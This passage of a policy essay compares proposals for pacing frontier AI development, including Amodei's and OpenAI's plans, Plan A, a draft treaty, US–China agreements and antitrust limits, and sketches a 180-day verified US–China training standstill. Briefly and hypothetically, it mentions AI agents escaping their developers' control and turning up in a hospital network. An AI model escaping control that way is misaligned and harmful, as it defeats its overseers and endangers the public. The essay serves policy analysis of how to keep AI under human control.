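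*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) names five principles for American law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improvement, and pacing. UA.News reports that, for pacing, Amodei considered a limit on compute but prefers to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without adequate safeguards. This rule would help A because it could apply to finished models as well as new ones. In principle it would cover the ministry's system, but someone would first have to know that the system existed and test it.

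Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. Amodei's fear of losing to China would not apply to a pause that China joined and kept, but he could still object because of AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely.

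OpenAI replied to the November essay within hours. Altman and Brockman proposed capping how much smarter than humans an AI system may become, and raising the cap as safety methods improve. Before moving up a level, a company would have to show that it had protected itself against that level's risks. The first test would be whether people can see and understand what the model is doing. UA.News notes that OpenAI does not explain what governments would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

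OpenAI wants to track capability with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, or piece of text. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to 1/2, its perplexity falls to 2. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Perplexity would also fail to capture much of what can change during a pause. For example, GPT-6 Astra had the same perplexity in both of its ARC-AGI-3 tests, but its scores were far apart.

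| Proposal | First step | Later steps | Nearest sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September | Evaluators inside companies | Limits among democracies; narrow deals with China | Inspection before limits |
| Amodei, November | Legal duties to assess, test and admit evaluators | Waiting periods; capability thresholds | Inspection before limits, in one country |
| OpenAI's reply | Showing that people can monitor a model | A cap that rises with safety | Inspection before limits, loosely |
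| AI Futures Project's Plan A | US–China deal with chip counts and monitoring devices | A hold of several years below superintelligence | Inspection and limits together |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty | Ban on large runs, with chip tracing and inspection | Continued checks on smaller runs and research | Inspection and limits together |
| Hardwired pause | Factories switch to inference-only chips | Owners phase out old chips | Pause first, with verification improving over time |
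| Institute for Progress | Companies publish more about internal models; US agencies collect more intelligence | A better-informed decision about limits | Disclosure first |

The draft treaty and Plan A are the most demanding for governments, because both sides have to accept limits and inspectors in the same agreement, but they leave less room for dispute over what the pause was supposed to cover. The Institute for Progress's measures are the least demanding, since the United States could adopt them without China. They would help A learn about B but would not require B to stop anything.

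### The argument over Plan A

Plan A delays superintelligence by about ten years beyond when the AI Futures Project otherwise expects it. Each country installs monitoring devices in the other's data centres. Both keep their newest computers where the other could destroy them, so a country that cheated would probably lose the chips it needed to get ahead. Laboratories publish their research so that no company can hide a dangerous breakthrough.

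One critic accepts most of these arrangements but worries about the people who would run them. Monitoring may show that 500 chips are missing, but an official still has to decide whether the cause is a clerical error or a secret project. The plan's appendix on how it could fail describes regulators who defer to companies and a leader who convinces himself that it is time to race ahead. Defenders can reply that the threat to the computers means no one gains by cheating, whoever is in charge. The critic answers that the threat can deter deliberate cheating but can't stop an honest official from explaining away awkward evidence.

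The critic is right about that, but the critic's remedy, a public code of conduct for officials, seems weak. Fixed deadlines would help more. If B had three days to account for the missing chips and A could then act, A's response would depend less on whether an official wanted to believe B.

A second critic wants to restrict the spread of research instead of publishing it, and would place American and Chinese researchers permanently in each other's laboratories. Another participant replied that both governments would then learn of any very efficient way to build superintelligence, and each could use it in secret. The critic conceded that this would still be very dangerous and said the main benefit would be delay. The ministry could use a good idea whether the research was published or kept secret, so neither approach solves that problem.

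The same critic would ban all new models but let widely deployed ones keep running, because those probably can't contribute to a loss of human control. This is a reasonable guess about models that millions of people have used, but the ministry's model hasn't been tested by such wide use.

Others think Plan A is too short or restricts the wrong thing. One supporter prefers tight limits on chip supply and estimates that these could gain 15 to 30 years in many circumstances. Plan A also describes a longer stop, called Plan S, and concedes that it might be the better choice.

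### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. After the Washington meeting, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which set the next exchange for November at the latest.

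China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the dialogue and the channel. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that the ministry did not adopt Trump's term "super intelligence" but said it respected the American wording. Different names need not prevent cooperation, but the governments left more important questions open. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that they had not specified which incidents would justify using the channel, what each side would share, or when the channel would start working. If A found one of B's agents in a hospital network, officials might have to settle those questions during the emergency.

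That same weekend, Trump said the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put its lead over China at a year or more and added, "I'm not looking to open it up." Read literally, these remarks exclude disclosure as well as a pause.

In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that Xi wanted the countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

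The most definite result was about military AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the next day that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he insists that the agreement has nothing to do with competition between the countries. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The governments also have to decide which operations are "major" and how much a person has to do. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes the outcome more loosely as "minimum guardrails" and reports that the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it.

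This promise and the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons both restrict how governments use AI systems, including those they already have. The two countries therefore agreed to limits on deployed systems before any limit on training. They did so without inspections, so A cannot learn from the promises what the ministry is running. A useful next step would be to agree on what counts as an incident and rehearse the first call, which would require neither brakes nor openness about models.

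### Why Chinese officials suspect a trap

A freeze would keep China in second place, and some of the Americans who call for restraint also want to make it harder for China to catch up. Amodei supports tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, and argues that a wider American lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate limits later. Chinese officials may take this to mean that the United States wants to negotiate once China's position is weaker.

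American policy has strengthened this impression. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the proposed slowdown an attempt to curb China's AI development "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

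Amodei has a serious reason for combining chip controls with a slowdown, since the controls make China less likely to overtake American companies that slow down. But they also make a slowdown less attractive to the Chinese government.

Sinha describes a model of this problem by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Two countries decide whether to race, and their choices depend on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of AI, and their uncertainty about whether there is anything to win. In one outcome, which the researchers call Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. According to Sinha, this outcome disappears if the follower becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if it has fewer chips.

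If that is right, A should share evidence of danger early. A detailed report on how A's own agents escaped might persuade B more than another speech about safety would. Sinha complains that the September essay devotes three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing. The model greatly simplifies politics, but A loses little by sharing a report if it first removes the details that would help an attacker.

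### When companies agree to pause together

A pause agreed between companies may be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, and judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

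If OpenAI and Anthropic promised each other to postpone their next models, a court could treat the promise as a restriction of output. Holland & Knight thinks that if it did, a good safety reason would probably not save the agreement. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978. A society of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous.

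Companies would be legally safer if they agreed to fund safety research together and each chose its own timetable than if they promised to slow down together. An existing law on joint research offers only partial protection. A company can also act alone, as Anthropic did when it postponed its training run and let evaluators in. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argues that the two leading companies need no permission to slow down, but this is true only if each acts separately, without a bargain between them.

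The government therefore has to act before developers can pause jointly. Holland & Knight points to a footnote in Amodei's September essay that mentions "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Congress could grant an exemption, or it could order all developers to pause, so that they would be obeying a law rather than making a private deal. If A and B agreed to a standstill, A would probably need such a law anyway, because a promise between A's companies would give B very little assurance.

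### A 180-day standstill

The following schedule is an illustration for A and B, using the invented details of the running example and calculations from earlier sections.

Before the standstill starts, A and B agree that it covers all training runs above 10²³ operations, including post-training. They allow smaller runs to correct dangerous behaviour, with tests before and after. They set up an inspectorate that both governments pay for, so that no company employs its own inspectors. A promises not to add export controls during the 180 days, so B has reason to believe that A isn't using the time to widen its lead. Each side may list secret state systems separately, giving only the number of chips and a sealed fingerprint of each model.

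The length depends on what B could do in secret. Satellites may miss a site with 10,000 H100s. If B used such a site for a run of 10²⁶ operations, it would need

10²⁶ / (10,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400) = 289 days

so a standstill of 180 days would end before B finished. A hidden site with ten times as many chips would need only 29 days, but it would be much easier to find.

The review dates depend on how wrong A might be about B. B would catch up in about 134 days, by Gan's formulas, if it secretly had as much compute as A, and in about 79 days if it also had a model only three months behind A's best. A should hold the first review before day 79 and the second before day 134.

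| Day | Step | Uncertainty it reduces | What may remain hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both sides stop covered training and exchange chip counts, sites and model fingerprints | Which systems B admits to having | Anything B left out |
| 1–30 | Inspectors count chips and seal idle ones; both sides may add forgotten systems without penalty | Whether declared chips exist; honest mistakes | What the running chips are doing |
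| 31–60 | Inspectors test declared commercial models and sample activity logs | How far behind B is, judging by those models | The strength of state systems |
| 60 | First review | Whether B gives access in practice | Undeclared sites |
| 61–120 | Inspectors compare sales records with chip counts and make up to five short-notice visits in each country | Whether B has a large hidden site | Small sites |
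| 120 | Second review | Whether the unexplained chips could matter | Who has those chips |
| 150 | Both sides decide whether to extend | Whether B will accept the same terms for longer | B's plans after that |
| 180 | The standstill ends unless both have agreed to extend it | | |

Suppose that during the first 30 days B's companies declare another 600 chips that they had forgotten in storage. This brings the total to 40,600, but sales records show that 41,000 reached the country. If B were secretly keeping the other 400, those chips could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations in 180 days, a fortieth of a run of 10²⁶. A could conclude that there was little danger of B using them to train a large new model. But A would still have good reason to ask where they were, because they could reach the 10²³ limit in about a week or run six copies of a model that needs 64 chips.

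An extension should last 90 days and require written consent from both sides. By day 150, inspectors must have visited every declared commercial site, B must have accounted for all but an agreed number of chips, and no dispute over an undeclared system may remain open. One extension would end on day 270, before day 289, when a hidden site of 10,000 chips could finish the run. A second would run past that date, so A should agree to it only if the search for hidden sites has improved.

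If B refuses access to a declared site, it gets three days to grant access or offer a narrower inspection that would settle the same question. After that, A may resume training on 14 days' notice. The delay gives a country with secrets to protect time to find an alternative. Meanwhile, A should keep its data and engineers ready for a quick restart.

If an undeclared system appears, B has three days to isolate and explain it, and inspectors then test it. If it is no stronger than B's declared models and old records support an innocent explanation, B adds it to the list. If it is stronger, A has misjudged the gap between the two sides and may resume one agreed training run. If the records show that B hid the system deliberately, both sides may resume training, but inspectors stay for another 30 days so that neither side has to guess what the other is doing. The talks can continue in all cases.

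If an official tells the inspectors about the ministry's model on day 95, and tests show that it is stronger than anything B declared, A restarts one run after losing about three months. If nobody tells them, the standstill will probably end without A learning of the model. A will then have given up six months of training in exchange for a checked count of B's commercial chips, tests of B's declared models, and experience of how B treats inspectors.
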